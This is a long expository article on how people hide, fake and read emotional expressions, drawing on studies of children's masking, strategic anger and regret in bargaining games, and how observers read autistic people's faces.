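Psychologists often study how children manage their facial expressions by giving them a disappointing gift. Carolyn Saarni made the method famous in 1984 with first-, third- and fifth-graders, who are roughly six, eight and ten years old. According to *Children's Nonverbal Displays of Winning and Losing*, the third- and fifth-graders smiled more at the gift than the first-graders did.

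Cole (1986), in *Children's Spontaneous Control of Facial Expression*, found the same behaviour in younger children, aged three to nine. She concluded that they tried to cover negative feelings with positive displays, girls more than boys. Their displays did not differ with age, though older children more often mentioned, without being asked, that they were controlling their expressions. In a second experiment, 20 girls aged three and four were disappointed either alone or with the examiner in the room, and those with the examiner held back their negative expressions.

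Other researchers have found that age matters. *Children's spontaneous emotional expressions while receiving (un)wanted prizes* cites studies in which three- to five-year-olds tended to show disappointment more than older children, and places the main improvement between eight and eleven. Preschoolers can evidently hide a feeling, but they may not do it reliably.

A child who smiles at a bad present is not always hiding disappointment. Seven-year-olds listening to something funny smiled more when another smiling child was with them, although they had nothing to hide. Researchers therefore need other evidence that a smiling child is disappointed.

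In a 2020 study, Ka I Ip, Twila Tardif and colleagues asked preschoolers in Ann Arbor, Beijing and Tokyo how they felt about a disappointing prize. They describe the study in an article for the Society for Personality and Social Psychology. Each child ranked several prizes, and the experimenter promised to come back with the favourite, such as bubbles, but brought the least favourite, such as a broken comb. Most of the children felt disappointed, and many said so. They were still more likely to smile when an adult gave them the prize, and looked sad only after the adult had left.

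The American children showed more sadness than the Chinese and Japanese children, both in company and alone. This probably wasn't because they felt worse, since the Chinese children were the most likely to say that they felt sad or bad, even though their faces stayed about equally neutral throughout. What the children in Beijing said was therefore better evidence of what they thought of the comb than their faces were.

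To hide disappointment politely, a child needs both the skill of holding back a frown and the skill of producing a smile. *Show Me How You Feel on Your Face* (2025) notes that observational studies of children's behaviour have often covered only how they tone emotions down.

### Knowing that other people do it

Three-year-olds who smile when given a broken comb as a present may just be doing what their parents taught them. Researchers use stories about other people to test whether children understand that a face can hide a feeling.

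In 1986 Paul Harris and colleagues used stories in which the main character has a stated reason to hide an emotion. Children said how the character would feel inside and how the character would look, choosing each time from "very happy", "a bit happy", "a bit sad" and "very sad". According to *The Distinction Between Real and Apparent Emotion in Pretend Play and Deception* (Sidera, Martí and Gabucio, 2008), four-year-olds gave different answers to the two questions only when the hidden emotion was negative. Children did not consistently make the distinction and explain it correctly until sometime between the ages of six and ten.

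Sidera and colleagues tested 103 children in Girona, Spain, and found that the task was much harder for them. In one story, a boy is sad but has a reason to make an observer think he is happy. The last picture shows him from behind, so the children had to work out what his face looked like. They chose from drawings of a happy, a sad and a frightened face, and said how he felt inside. The researchers then asked directly whether he could look happy while feeling sad, and why.

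| Age | Gave him a different face and feeling without help | Agreed that he could look happy and feel sad | Explained that he was controlling his face |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 (37 children) | 1 child | 41% | 5% |
| 6 (35 children) | 1 child | 34% | 14% |
| 7 (31 children) | No children | 39% | 26% |

Children of all three ages were about equally willing to agree, but some may have said yes to please an adult. Their explanations are a better test, and these improved with age. The researchers also accepted explanations that gave the boy a new reason to be happy, which the table leaves out. With these included, 27% of five-year-olds and 52% of seven-year-olds explained the difference correctly in at least one of two stories.

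In the other story, the boy had to look happy as part of a game. The happy face was chosen by 81 of the 103 children, but only two of the 103 gave him a feeling that differed from his face. Nearly all the others seem to have thought that if he was playing at being happy, he felt happy.

The answer options may explain part of the difference from Harris's results. In Harris's study, a child who said that a character felt very sad but looked only a bit sad would have given two different answers and so seemed to understand. The three drawings in Girona had no milder version of sadness. Children may understand that people can tone a feeling down before they understand that people can show the opposite feeling.

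How much the story tells the child matters too. Wu and Schulz describe a story that researchers read to preschoolers, in which Michelle forgets her teddy bear when she goes to stay with her cousin. The story says that she is really sad, that she doesn't want her cousin to see it, and that her cousin would call her a baby. A child can answer correctly just by remembering these details.

Jackie Gnepp and Debra Hess (1986) gave pupils much less information, telling them what had happened and how the character felt but not that the character wanted to hide the feeling. Children did not predict polite words until third grade, and even adolescents often failed to predict that the character would control their face. Wu and Schulz point out that such stories may instead underestimate children, since a child can reasonably assume that the character isn't trying to be polite.

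Children also seem to understand polite words earlier than polite faces, and they use polite words early. Victoria Talwar and Kang Lee (2002) had an experimenter with lipstick on her nose ask children how she looked, and some three-year-olds told her she looked okay.

Home life may affect which kinds of masking children understand. In families that express more negative emotion, children tend to be better at understanding why people hide feelings to protect themselves, and worse at understanding why people hide them to be kind.

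Children find hidden emotion hard to understand even compared with other facts about the mind. In 2004 Henry Wellman and David Liu ranked a series of theory-of-mind tasks by difficulty for preschoolers. The easiest was understanding that people can want different things. Next came understanding that they can believe different things, then that they can be ignorant of something, then that they can believe something false. The hardest was understanding that someone can feel one emotion and show another. When Wellman and colleagues (2006) gave the tasks to preschoolers in Beijing, the children understood ignorance before differences in belief, but hidden emotion was still the hardest.

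One likely reason is that hiding a feeling involves a belief about another person's mind. Michelle wants her cousin to think she isn't sad. Children who do better on tests about what one person thinks another person thinks also understand self-protective masking better. Researchers disagree about whether polite masking requires the same kind of reasoning.

In *Children's Understanding of the Distinction Between Real and Apparent Emotions*, some four-year-olds experienced first-hand a face that did not match a feeling, and others learned why people might conceal pleasure. Both groups made modest gains compared with children who had no training.

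Children may still do well at a related task, in which a face suggests one emotion and the person's posture or situation suggests another. *The Development of Selective Attention in Children's Emotion Reasoning* (Stein, 2026) reports that children and adults generally take the context into account. But a child can use the context to decide what a face expresses without considering that the person may be hiding something.

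### What a polite face gives away

Children are good at inverse appraisal long before they can allow for masking. *Emotion as information in early social learning*, by Wu, Schulz and colleagues, reviews experiments with sincere emotional displays. In one, Anne moves Sally's toy while Sally is away. If Sally comes back looking angry, children infer that she saw Anne move it and will look in the new place. If she looks happy, they infer that she didn't see and will look in the old place.

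In Wu and Schulz's 2017 basketball experiments, a fan showed a player one emotion and a different one behind the player's back, so children had to consider that an expression might not match the fan's feelings. In one version, the Tigers had beaten the Lions. The fan looked sad as he passed the player in a room too noisy for talking, then happy once the player couldn't see him. Children had to say which team the fan supported and which team the player played for, though they never saw the player's face.

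When the public face came first, the 16 children aged seven and eight did no better than chance on either question, while the 16 aged nine and ten did better than chance on both. The researchers suspected that the younger children had trouble reinterpreting a face they had already accepted as sincere, so they showed new children the private face first. In this order, seven- and eight-year-olds succeeded on both questions, but five- and six-year-olds still did not. Each group had only 16 children, so these age boundaries are approximate. The 2019 study by Wu and Schulz, in which even seven-year-olds succeeded, is stronger evidence because it tested far more children, over five experiments.

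Some invented numbers illustrate the reasoning. Suppose the fan and the player are each equally likely to favour either team. In front of the player, the fan matches his face to the player's result 80% of the time and shows his own feelings the other 20%. Behind the player's back, the fan shows his own feelings 90% of the time.

| What the reader has seen | Chance that the fan supports the Lions | Chance that the player is a Lion |
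|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 50% | 50% |
| Only a sad face in front of the player | 60% | 90% |
| Only a happy face behind the player's back | 10% | 50% |
| Both | 14% | 98% |

The fan would probably have looked sad in front of any losing player, so his sad public face is weak evidence about him but strong evidence about the player. His private face is not evidence about the player by itself, but it makes the public face more informative because it indicates that the fan was probably not showing his own disappointment.

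In terms of the longer formula, P(x | e, a, c, m, k), the children used the display x to learn about the audience a as well as the emotion e. If the fan always politely matched his expression to the player's result, children could infer the player's team with certainty from his public face, but could learn nothing about which team he supported.

This helps Tom less than it would help another guest. Nora's smile suggests that she thinks Tom wants her to like the cookbook, and Tom already knows that he does. But a guest who didn't know who had brought the book might guess it was Tom from the way she beamed at him when she unwrapped it.

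The fan's face shows only what he believes about the player. If the player changed teams last week and the fan hasn't heard, anyone who infers the player's team from the fan's face will be wrong. Similarly, a hostess who pretends to love opera because she thinks her guest adores it shows only what she believes about her guest's taste.

The experiments were also simpler than real life, with two teams, two emotions, and both faces in view on picture cards throughout. A child could have answered correctly by matching the face the player saw to the player's side and the other face to the fan's. Wu and Schulz argue that the task requires reasoning about what one person thinks another wants, but the 2017 results also fit this simpler rule. The younger children's failure suggests only that the rule, if children use it, isn't obvious at five.

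Most of the evidence that children learn from other people's emotions comes from industrialised Western societies, where adults often exaggerate their displays. Wu and colleagues ask whether children in less expressive societies rely on faces as much. They also wonder whether adults exaggerate or even feign emotion for babies, as they exaggerate their speech. If so, many children first learn to link expressions to feelings from faces that show more than the adults feel.

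Both ways of solving the basketball task depend on the fan's motive for copying the player's presumed feelings, which is to be kind, or at least to avoid trouble. Other people fake an expression to get something. A buyer might frown at a price in front of the seller, then grin outside the shop. A child who applied the basketball rule here would wrongly conclude that the seller had been hoping for a lower price.

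## When do people show or fake emotion to influence others?

Felix finds a secondhand piano in Ruth's shop and frowns at the price, though he is delighted with it. When Ruth doesn't lower the price, he loses his temper, or seems to, and threatens to leave without the piano. In the formula P(x | e, a, c, m, k), his display, x, now depends at least as much on his motive, m, as on his feeling, e.

Ruth has good reason to doubt Felix's threat to walk out. If he is willing to pay full price for the piano, he would only hurt himself by leaving.

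### Emotions as commitments

The economist Thomas Schelling explained how someone can make a threat like this believable. Chlaß and Miettinen (2025), in *Commitment in Sequential Bargaining*, credit him with first showing, in 1956, how bargainers can gain by reducing their own freedom of choice. Reed and DeScioli (2017), in *The Emotional Moves of a Rational Actor*, give the example of a general who burns the bridges behind his own army. The enemy can see that he will never retreat, and may retreat instead. Similarly, a hot-headed house seller may get a better price than a calm one if buyers believe that he would rather lose the sale than give in.

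In the 1980s, other economists developed this into a theory of emotions, Jack Hirshleifer in *On the Emotions as Guarantors of Threats and Promises* (1987) and Robert Frank in *Passions Within Reason* (1988). *Robert Frank's Passions Within Reason* (Collins, 2012) summarises Frank's proposal that guilt can stop people from cheating when a cool calculation favours it, and that anger can make them punish a cheat even when they lose more than they gain by it.

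These emotions help a person only if they are visible to others. Frank's *If Homo Economicus Could Choose His Own Utility Function* (1987) uses the example of blushing. A blush may expose a lie and embarrass the liar, but people have more reason to trust someone who blushes.

If anger works like this, observers must be able to predict who will get angry when treated badly, and angry people must really do destructive things. *Predictably Angry* tested both assumptions with the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split some money and the other accepts the offer or rejects it, leaving both with nothing. The researchers photographed responders before telling them about the game. They later showed observers pairs of photographs, each with one person who had rejected a low offer and one who had accepted. Observers picked out the rejecter 10% better than chance. Responders who were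 angry about a low offer were also more likely to reject it. So people can see a little of someone's temper in advance, but not enough for Ruth to rely on with one customer.

Other evidence suggests that some people act on anger even when they can't show it to the person who caused it. *The private rejection of unfair offers and emotional commitment* reports that 60–70% of responders rejected unfair offers in the standard game. When a rejection took away only the responder's share, 30–40% still rejected. The rate was similar when responders also couldn't show the proposer their anger by rejecting.

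### When does an outburst carry information?

Ruth can learn something from an outburst only if calm customers have less to gain from one than angry customers do. A costly signal is credible because faking it leaves the sender worse off. Suppose an outburst wins a customer such as Felix a concession worth 10, and the effort and embarrassment of making a scene amount to 2 if he is angry and 12 if he is calm. Angry customers then gain 8 and calm ones would lose 2, so only angry customers make a scene, and Ruth can safely conclude that anyone who does is angry.

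Now suppose calm customers practise until an outburst costs them only 5. They gain 5 by making a scene, so everyone does, and Ruth learns nothing from it. Whether the signal is reliable depends on what it costs imitators, not honest people. Ruth could trust outbursts that cost angry customers nothing, as long as they still cost calm customers 12.

Ruth would presumably notice that everyone was shouting. Suppose a sale earns her 20 at full price and 10 after a concession, and a fifth of her customers are angry enough to leave if she refuses. If everybody makes a scene, she should refuse, because four in five will pay in full anyway. But if she never gives in, customers gain nothing by faking anger, and the remaining outbursts come from people who can't help themselves. Giving in then becomes worthwhile again.

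Ruth and her customers can settle between these extremes, where a quarter of the calm customers fake an outburst and she gives in half the time. Half of the outbursts she sees are then sincere, so an outburst should raise her estimate that a customer is angry from 20% to 50%. Before calm customers started faking, it would have raised her estimate to 100%.

### Why honest people and cheats coexist

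In *The Evolution of Defectors and Cooperators*, Frank argues that imitators survive because checking everyone's character takes effort, so honest people sometimes take a chance. If every cheat had a letter D on their forehead, he says, cheats would have to deal with one another and would die out.

An invented example shows how this produces a stable mixture. Suppose two honest people who deal with each other earn 10 each, and two cheats earn 4 each. When a cheat deals with an honest person, the cheat earns 14 and the honest person gets nothing. Honest people can pay 2 to check possible partners and deal only with other honest people, which leaves them with 8. If they don't check, they earn on average 10 times the honest share of the population, which exceeds 8 only if more than 80% of people are honest.

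Honest people check for cheats when cheats are common, which makes cheats do badly until they become so rare that nobody checks and they do well again. The model's population settles at about 80% honest, or 60% if checking lowers a person's payoff by 4 instead of 2. On this account, faked warmth and remorse should be more common where sincerity is harder to check, such as among strangers who will never meet again.

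*Strategic dynamics of social mimicry* (2013) models people who pass themselves off as something they aren't. Under some conditions in the model, higher stakes lead their targets to check more carefully, so fewer impostors try and fewer succeed.

The evolutionary part of Frank's theory faces a different objection. Much of the evidence comes from the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each of two players earns more by defecting, whatever the other does, but both earn more if both cooperate than if both defect. People who talk face to face before playing can predict their partner's choice better than chance, which supporters count in favour of theories like Frank's. However, Fehr and Fischbacher (2005) point out in *Altruists with Green Beards* that selfish players still earned more than people who cooperated if others did. If so, evolution would favour the selfish players, however easy the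 cooperative ones were to recognise.

Frank's defenders can accept this and still keep part of his theory. *The red-beard evolutionary explanation of human sociality* separates his claims about emotions and visible markers from his model of how cooperation evolved. Anger could make threats more believable today even if it didn't evolve for that purpose.

### Posed faces that people believe

In *The Commitment Function of Angry Facial Expressions* (2014), Reed, DeScioli and Pinker tested whether looking angry gets people better offers. They had 870 people play the ultimatum game online as proposers, each with one dollar to split. Before making an offer, each proposer read the responder's demand for either 50% or 70% of the money and watched a short clip of her looking angry or neutral.

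The angry face raised offers only when the responder demanded 70%. Responders often reject offers below half, so proposers probably believed a demand for 50% whatever her expression. This suggests that the angry face made a doubtful threat more credible, rather than simply frightening people into being generous.

The experiment doesn't show that angry expressions are honest signals, although the researchers concluded that they are. The responder was an actress whose expression was "literally faked", according to Reed in the Association for Psychological Science's *Angry Faces Back Up Verbal Threats, Making Them Seem More Credible*. The proposers behaved as if anger were hard to fake, and the actress took advantage of that belief. Angry clips also raised offers when the researchers said the clips showed a "typical responder" instead of the proposer's own partner, which is harder to explain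 if proposers were judging how committed one particular person was.

Reed and DeScioli found similar effects for sadness and fear, again using an actress. In one game, two players each caught 90 fish, worth a cent apiece, and the second player claimed to have lost hers in a storm. Participants could give her up to 30 fish. They gave an average of about 17 if she looked sad and 11 if she looked neutral. When the researchers told participants that she really had lost her fish, her expression no longer made a reliable difference. Looking sad apparently helped her by making her story more believable, not by arousing sympathy.

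In another game, a scout warned participants which direction enemy warriors were coming from. Participants knew there was a 25% chance that the scout was loyal and telling the truth. Of those who saw a neutral face, 25% believed her, compared with 39% of those who saw a frightened one. Looking frightened did not reliably help a merchant who claimed he had no stolen gold in his cart, so fear seems to make claims of danger more believable but not other claims.

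The scout faked her fear, and it did not indicate whether she was loyal. If a quarter of the scouts were loyal, someone who ignored her face and never believed her would have been right 75% of the time, compared with about 55% for the participants who saw her look frightened.

### Exaggerated and faked anger

People sometimes exaggerate emotions without being told to when they might benefit. Eduardo Andrade and Teck-Hua Ho (2009) gave one player in each pair $10 to divide with an anonymous partner who had to accept any offer. According to Innovations Report's *Don't Worry, be Angry*, every proposer kept the larger share, and the receivers then reported how angry they were. In the bargaining game that followed, receivers could communicate their anger before the proposer made a final offer. According to Van Dijk et al. (2018), they communicated more anger than they had felt. Such reports are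 among the easiest displays to fake because anyone can exaggerate a rating of their own anger with little effort.

People also adjust their facial expressions to influence others. In *The Strategic Display of Emotions* (Chen, Hopfensitz and colleagues, 2019), a manager chose one of two workers for a task after looking at their pictures. The researchers varied whether the workers would want the task. Workers changed their expressions to suit their incentives, which benefited them, though they could have gained more by doing it better.

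An expression like this can still reveal what someone wants if the observer knows what it is for. Suppose Priya asks her waiters who can work on New Year's Eve, and one suddenly looks exhausted. She learns little about how tired he is, but she can guess that he doesn't want the shift. This fits Fridlund's view that displays signal what people want from their audience. Felix's frown is less useful to Ruth because she already knew he wanted to pay less.

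Whether anger helps a bargainer depends on the situation. Van Dijk, Van Kleef and colleagues (2008) found in three experiments that people expect an angry bargainer to reject low offers. But anger could backfire when the other side could deceive the angry person or had little to lose from a rejection. An opponent who fears rejection can avoid it by making a generous offer or, if the rules allow, by lying.

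Faking emotion also carries the risk that the other side sees through it. In one experiment in Côté, Hideg and van Kleef's *The consequences of faking anger in negotiations* (2013), people negotiating face to face made higher demands when their counterpart faked anger. In another, described in Pacific Standard's *Anger is a Valuable Negotiation Tool*, participants watched a video of an actor playing a possible car buyer and decided how much to ask for the car. They asked for more when the buyer faked anger than when he was neutral, and for the least when his anger was real. Participants thought the really angry buyer was tough, but they didn't trust the one who was faking.

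This result seems to conflict with Reed's, since his actress posed her anger and got more money. Part of the explanation may be that Reed's proposers saw one brief clip, while people negotiating face to face have longer to notice that something is wrong. The actress may also have been more convincing.

Many experiments on anger in bargaining use a trained actor or a computer program to deliver the emotion, so they can't show what happens when ordinary negotiators fake anger themselves. *Strategic consequences of emotional misrepresentation in negotiation* (Campagna et al., 2016) reports four studies that tested this. Faked anger brought little immediate benefit and did lasting damage. It angered the other person, which made the faker genuinely angry, and each trusted the other less. The researchers call this "blowback". Researchers could easily miss this harm if an experiment ended as soon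 as the players agreed on a price.

People seem to mind feigned happiness less than feigned anger. *So You Want Me to Believe You're Happy or Angry?* found that negotiators punished opponents less for feigning happiness when they were angry than for feigning anger when they were happy.

Penalties for faking can keep anger informative even if people are bad at spotting fakes. Suppose calm customers can fake anger at a cost of 5, as before, but Ruth now raises her price by 10 whenever she thinks someone is faking. Calm customers gain from faking only if she catches fewer than one fake in four. If she is as good at this as the average judge in Bond and DePaulo's studies of lies, she might catch 30% of fakes and wrongly suspect about 22% of sincere customers. Calm customers then lose 1 on average by faking, while angry ones still gain about 3.6 by showing their anger. But once calm customers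 stop faking, Ruth has less reason to stay suspicious, and the fakers may return, as cheats do in Frank's model when nobody checks.

### The same face after different events

Ruth must also consider what a display is a reaction to. *Reading People's Minds from Emotion Expressions in Interdependent Decision Making* (De Melo, Carnevale and colleagues, 2014) reports five experiments on this using the prisoner's dilemma. In the first, 40 people played 25 rounds against an animated character called Ethan. One version of Ethan looked joyful when both players cooperated and regretful when he defected while the participant cooperated. The other version did the reverse. Participants cooperated in 45% of rounds with the first Ethan and 24% with the second, although both used the same two expressions.

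The second experiment separated the effects of joy and regret. The researchers asked 926 people online to imagine playing one round with Ethan and to rate how likely he was to cooperate in the next, on a scale from 1 to 7. Ethan reacted with his face, with a written message, with both or not at all. In the joy message he said that he liked the outcome, and in the regret message he said that he disliked it and blamed himself.

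| What had just happened | Ethan's reaction | Shown on his face | Put into words | No reaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperated | Joy | 4.93 | 4.68 | 3.70 |
| Both cooperated | Regret | 2.90 | 2.44 | 3.98 |
| Ethan exploited the participant | Joy | 2.67 | 2.98 | 2.91 |
| Ethan exploited the participant | Regret | 4.63 | 5.02 | 3.21 |

Regret had opposite effects depending on what had happened. When Ethan showed regret after mutual cooperation, people inferred that he wished he had defected and expected less cooperation from him. When he showed it after exploiting someone, they inferred that he was sorry and expected more.

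The evidence for a similar reversal with smiles is weaker. A smile after mutual cooperation raised expectations, but a smile after exploitation made no reliable difference. De Melo and colleagues suggest that people may have assumed a successful exploiter was pleased whether or not he smiled. In a later experiment with 1,256 people, a smile after both players had defected lowered expectations.

The messages had much the same effect as the faces, so people seem to have responded to Ethan's appraisal of the outcome. This is good evidence that people use inverse appraisal when money or points are at stake.

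In the first experiment, both versions of Ethan defected in the opening round and then copied whatever the participant had done in the previous round, so his expressions gave no information about his next move. Participants who defected because he looked competitive gave up points, since he would have repaid cooperation with cooperation.

### A model with no room for fakers

Terada, de Melo and colleagues, in *A Bayesian Model of Mind Reading from Decisions and Emotions* (2025), turned this kind of reasoning into a formula. They describe how much a player cares about each side's points by an angle, θ. The player's satisfaction with an outcome depends on cos θ × (own points) + sin θ × (the other player's points). At 0° a player cares only about their own points, and at 45° they care about both players' equally. An observer who sees a player's choices and expressions can estimate the angle:

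P(θ | choice, emotion, outcome) ∝ P(choice | θ) × P(emotion | θ, outcome) × P(θ)

P(emotion | θ, outcome) is the probability that a player with angle θ shows a given emotion after an outcome, predicted from how that player would appraise it. A player near 45° will probably show joy after mutual cooperation and regret after exploiting someone, while a player near 0° will probably do the opposite. The observer repeats the calculation after each round, using the latest estimate of θ as the new prior.

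Terada and colleagues tested the model on data from an earlier experiment, in which 711 people played 20 rounds against a partner that researchers had set to be either generous or extortionate and to show cooperative, competitive or neutral emotions. The angles the model inferred correlated at .36 with participants' final ratings of their partner's reputation, and its predictions of cooperation correlated at .42 with what participants expected in the last round. The model therefore accounts for only about 13% of the variation in ratings and 18% of the variation in expectations.

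The formula treats every display as honest, because emotion depends only on the player's angle and the outcome, with no term for a motive to mislead. When an extortionate partner showed cooperative emotions, the model rated that partner as more concerned for others than the exploitative strategy suggested. In *Inferring Intentions from Emotion Expressions in Social Decision Making*, Gratch and de Melo (2019) note that displays may work less well, or even backfire, if people don't think they are truthful, and call for research on how people perceive misleading ones.

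An example with invented numbers shows how much a selfish player can gain by faking regret when an observer treats it as a sign of cooperativeness. Suppose a partner is equally likely to be cooperative or selfish. Cooperative players exploit others in 20% of rounds and look sorry afterwards 80% of the time. Selfish players exploit others in 70% of rounds, and the observer assumes that they look sorry only 20% of the time. If the partner exploits the observer once and then looks sorry, the observer puts the chance that the partner is cooperative at 53%. If this happens five times in a row, the figure rises to 66%.

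If selfish players have in fact learned to look sorry 80% of the time, a partner's show of regret is not evidence of whether they are selfish, and only their behaviour counts. The probability that the partner is not selfish should then be 22% after one exploitation and 0.2% after five. But the observer thinks better of the partner after each betrayal, because each one comes with another apology.

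To avoid this mistake, the observer could allow for selfish players who fake regret, as Priya allowed for diners who smile at everything. The observer could also check what the player does next, since someone who is sorry should be more likely to cooperate in the next round or give back some of the points. A selfish player would be less willing to give back points than to look sorry, so giving back points is a much better signal of regret.

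Sincere displays can also work against people, because others may take advantage of them. Reed and DeScioli describe an experiment in which players talked before a prisoner's dilemma. Those who smiled more were more likely to cooperate, whether or not their smiles involved the eye muscle, but their partners were not reliably more likely to cooperate in return. Gratch and de Melo report a study by Stratou and colleagues (2015) in which players could see each other over video but could not talk. Smiles again predicted cooperation, and players were more likely to defect against an opponent who looked about to cooperate. Someone who intends to cooperate may therefore do better to hide it by keeping a blank face.

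## What if a face habitually shows less, or shows it differently?

A player may keep a blank face to hide a plan, but many blank faces aren't meant to hide anything. Some people move their faces less than others, or differently.

A reader who doesn't know this may take a small movement for a small feeling, as Priya did with Leon, or misread an unfamiliar movement as a different feeling.

### How autistic people's faces differ

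*Positive, negative, neutral—or unknown?* traces how successive editions of the American diagnostic manual have described unusual emotional expression in autism, from "bizarre" responses to a "fixed stare" and, now, a lack of facial expressions. Comparisons between the expressions of autistic and non-autistic people are slightly circular, because clinicians are more likely to diagnose autism in people whose faces already look unusual to them.

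*Alexithymia and Atypical Facial Expressions in Individuals with Autism Spectrum Disorders* (Trevisan, 2018) pooled 39 studies of 1,358 people, about half of them autistic. The table gives the average differences in standard deviations, with a minus sign where autistic people scored lower.

| What researchers measured | Difference | Number of results |
|---|---|---|
| Whether expressions suited the social situation | −1.27 | 8 |
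| How natural expressions looked to observers | −1.03 | 11 |
| How accurately people copied others' expressions without instructions | −0.55 | 7 |
| How often or how long people made expressions | −0.38 | 18 |
| How accurately people posed an expression on request | −0.33 | 9 |
| How intense expressions were | −0.06 (not reliable) | 9 |

On average, autistic people's expressions were as strong as other people's, but less frequent and less natural-looking. The difference in frequency is modest. If the scores follow bell curves of equal width and we pick one autistic and one non-autistic person at random, there is about a 61% chance that the autistic person shows expressions less often, and about a 77% chance that their expressions look less natural. A stranger is therefore more likely to find an autistic person's expressions unusual than to find them infrequent.

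These averages also overstate what autism itself contributes. The overall difference was 0.73 standard deviations in studies of autistic people with intellectual disabilities, 0.20 in studies of those without, and 0.18 when researchers had matched the groups on both age and intellectual ability. It was also larger for spontaneous reactions, which are mostly what Tom and Priya see, than for expressions posed on request.

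Ratings of oddness don't show which movements differ. Keating, Sowden-Carvalho and colleagues (2026), in *Mismatching Expressions*, used motion capture to record 25 autistic and 26 non-autistic adults posing anger, happiness and sadness, both silently and while speaking. They transferred every recording to the same animated face so that differences in face shape would not look like differences in movement. The autistic participants used their mouths more and their eyebrows less than the non-autistic participants when posing anger, and tended to raise the upper lip more when posing sadness. Their smiles when posing happiness were smaller and did not reach the eyes.

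Someone who treats crinkled eyes as the sign of real enjoyment would therefore tend to doubt an autistic person's smile. But these smiles were posed, so they can't show how the same people smile when they're pleased.

### What observers make of these faces

Brewer, Biotti and colleagues (2015), in *Can Neurotypical Individuals Read Autistic Facial Expressions?*, photographed 15 autistic and 12 non-autistic adults posing six emotions. Viewers saw each picture for less than a second and chose one of the six emotions. They were right about 54% of non-autistic faces and 51% of autistic ones, where guessing would give 17%. The gap looked widest for happiness. When people posed without help, non-autistic viewers recognised 88% of the happy non-autistic faces and 67% of the happy autistic ones, although the study could not establish that the gap varied between emotions.

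Brewer and colleagues also tested two explanations for the difference. If autistic people did not realise that faces inform others, asking participants to show an emotion so that the experimenter could guess it should have helped the autistic group more. If autistic people could not feel what their faces were doing, seeing themselves on a screen should also have helped that group more. Each change helped both groups equally, so neither explanation fits well.

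A three-point gap on posed photographs would rarely mislead anyone. Sheppard, Pillai and colleagues (2016) tested real reactions in *How easy is it to read the minds of people with Autism*. They secretly filmed 20 autistic and 20 non-autistic boys and young men as a researcher told them a joke, kept them waiting, described a series of mishaps or gave them three compliments. Thirty viewers then watched silent clips, averaging about seven seconds, and guessed what had happened. The viewers' guesses were less accurate for the autistic participants in every situation except the joke.

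A second group of viewers rated how expressive each person was, and rated the autistic participants as less expressive only when the researcher had complimented them. Both groups of participants seemed equally expressive during the waiting and the mishaps, yet viewers still found the autistic participants harder to read. Less movement may therefore explain the mistakes about compliments, but unfamiliar movement better explains the others.

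Viewers may also have guessed wrongly because the participants felt differently about the event. If a teenager finds a stranger's compliments awkward, he will look awkward, and a viewer who guesses that he has been kept waiting is wrong about the event but may be right that he is uncomfortable. Only five people in each group experienced each situation, so a few unusual reactions could have greatly affected the results.

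Cheang, Skjevling and colleagues (2024), in *Do you feel me?*, came closer to testing whether observers recognise the feeling. Autistic and non-autistic narrators described emotional events in their lives and rated how strongly they felt as they spoke. Viewers then rated the narrators' feelings moment by moment. For happy stories, the average correlation between the two sets of ratings was .87 for non-autistic narrators and .78 for autistic ones. For sad stories, it was .91 and .86. The two groups did not differ reliably for anger or fear.

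The study had only two autistic narrators and two non-autistic ones, so the results may reflect the personalities of four people. *Nuances of Double Empathy in Autistic and Non-Autistic People* reports a similar experiment with five autistic and five non-autistic storytellers, watched by 141 autistic and 94 non-autistic viewers. On average, viewers read autistic and non-autistic storytellers about equally well. Storytellers also put some of their feelings into words, which viewers of Sheppard's silent clips could not hear.

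### Disliking what is hard to read

Observers also judge the people they are trying to read. *Neurotypical Peers are Less Willing to Interact with Those with Autism* (Sasson, Faso and colleagues, 2017) reports three studies in which non-autistic observers formed far less favourable impressions of autistic people from brief samples of their behaviour, and were less willing to interact with them.

*First Impressions Towards Autistic People* (2025) combines 221 results from 21 articles. Observers judged autistic people less favourably from still images, sound, and video with or without sound, but not from written transcripts. The bias is therefore mainly a response to how autistic people look and sound, not what they say. Listening to the voice instead of watching the face would not remove it, but reading the words might.

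One possible reason is that people dislike those they can't read. Alkhaldi, Sheppard and Mitchell (2019), in *Is There a Link Between Autistic People Being Perceived Unfavorably*, showed Sheppard's clips to new viewers. The easier a person's reaction had been to interpret, the more favourably the new viewers rated him, whether or not he was autistic (correlations of .58 and .63). The researchers note that other explanations are possible. For example, an unusual way of moving might make someone both less liked and harder to read.

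The same misreading can happen in a job interview, where an interviewer may underestimate an autistic applicant's enthusiasm and like her less, even if she wants the job as much as anyone.

### Who fails to understand whom?

Psychologists long blamed these misunderstandings on autistic people's difficulty in reading others. In 2012 Damian Milton, an autistic sociologist, proposed that non-autistic people also have difficulty reading autistic people, and called this mutual difficulty the double empathy problem. *The social self* quotes his description of it as a breakdown in mutual understanding that can happen between any two people but is more likely when their dispositions are very different.

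The studies by Sheppard and Cheang support part of this idea, since non-autistic people had trouble reading autistic ones. The idea also implies that autistic people should understand one another better than non-autistic people understand them. But Brewer and colleagues found that autistic viewers recognised autistic facial expressions no better than non-autistic viewers did, which suggests that each autistic person's expressions differ from the norm in their own way. The few autistic viewers who saw pictures of themselves did better with those (63% correct) than with pictures of other autistic people (50%), though they may have remembered posing. In the experiment with ten storytellers, autistic viewers seemed slightly better than non-autistic viewers at following autistic storytellers, but the difference fell just short of statistical significance.

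The best-known evidence for Milton's idea comes from a study of 72 people who passed a story along a chain, as in the game of Telephone. Chains of autistic people preserved as many details as chains of non-autistic people, and mixed chains lost more. *Information transfer within and between autistic and non-autistic people* (Crompton, Foster and colleagues, 2025) reports a repeat of the study by some of the same researchers, with 311 people in three cities and predictions fixed in advance. This time the mixed chains did as well as the others. For a fictional story, the results were about eight times as likely if the type of chain made no difference as if it did. For a factual story, they were 125 times as likely.

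Rapport did not follow the predicted pattern either. People telling the story reported the most rapport in non-autistic chains, and similarly low rapport in autistic and mixed chains. But people who knew whether their partners were autistic tended to report more rapport, which suggests that people accept unfamiliar behaviour more easily when they have an explanation for it.

This is good evidence that autistic people can pass on information well. It is weaker evidence about reading feelings, because someone can repeat a story without noticing whether the teller enjoyed telling it. Crompton and colleagues also suggest that autistic participants may have worked hard to seem non-autistic, which could have made the mixed chains run more smoothly than ordinary conversations.

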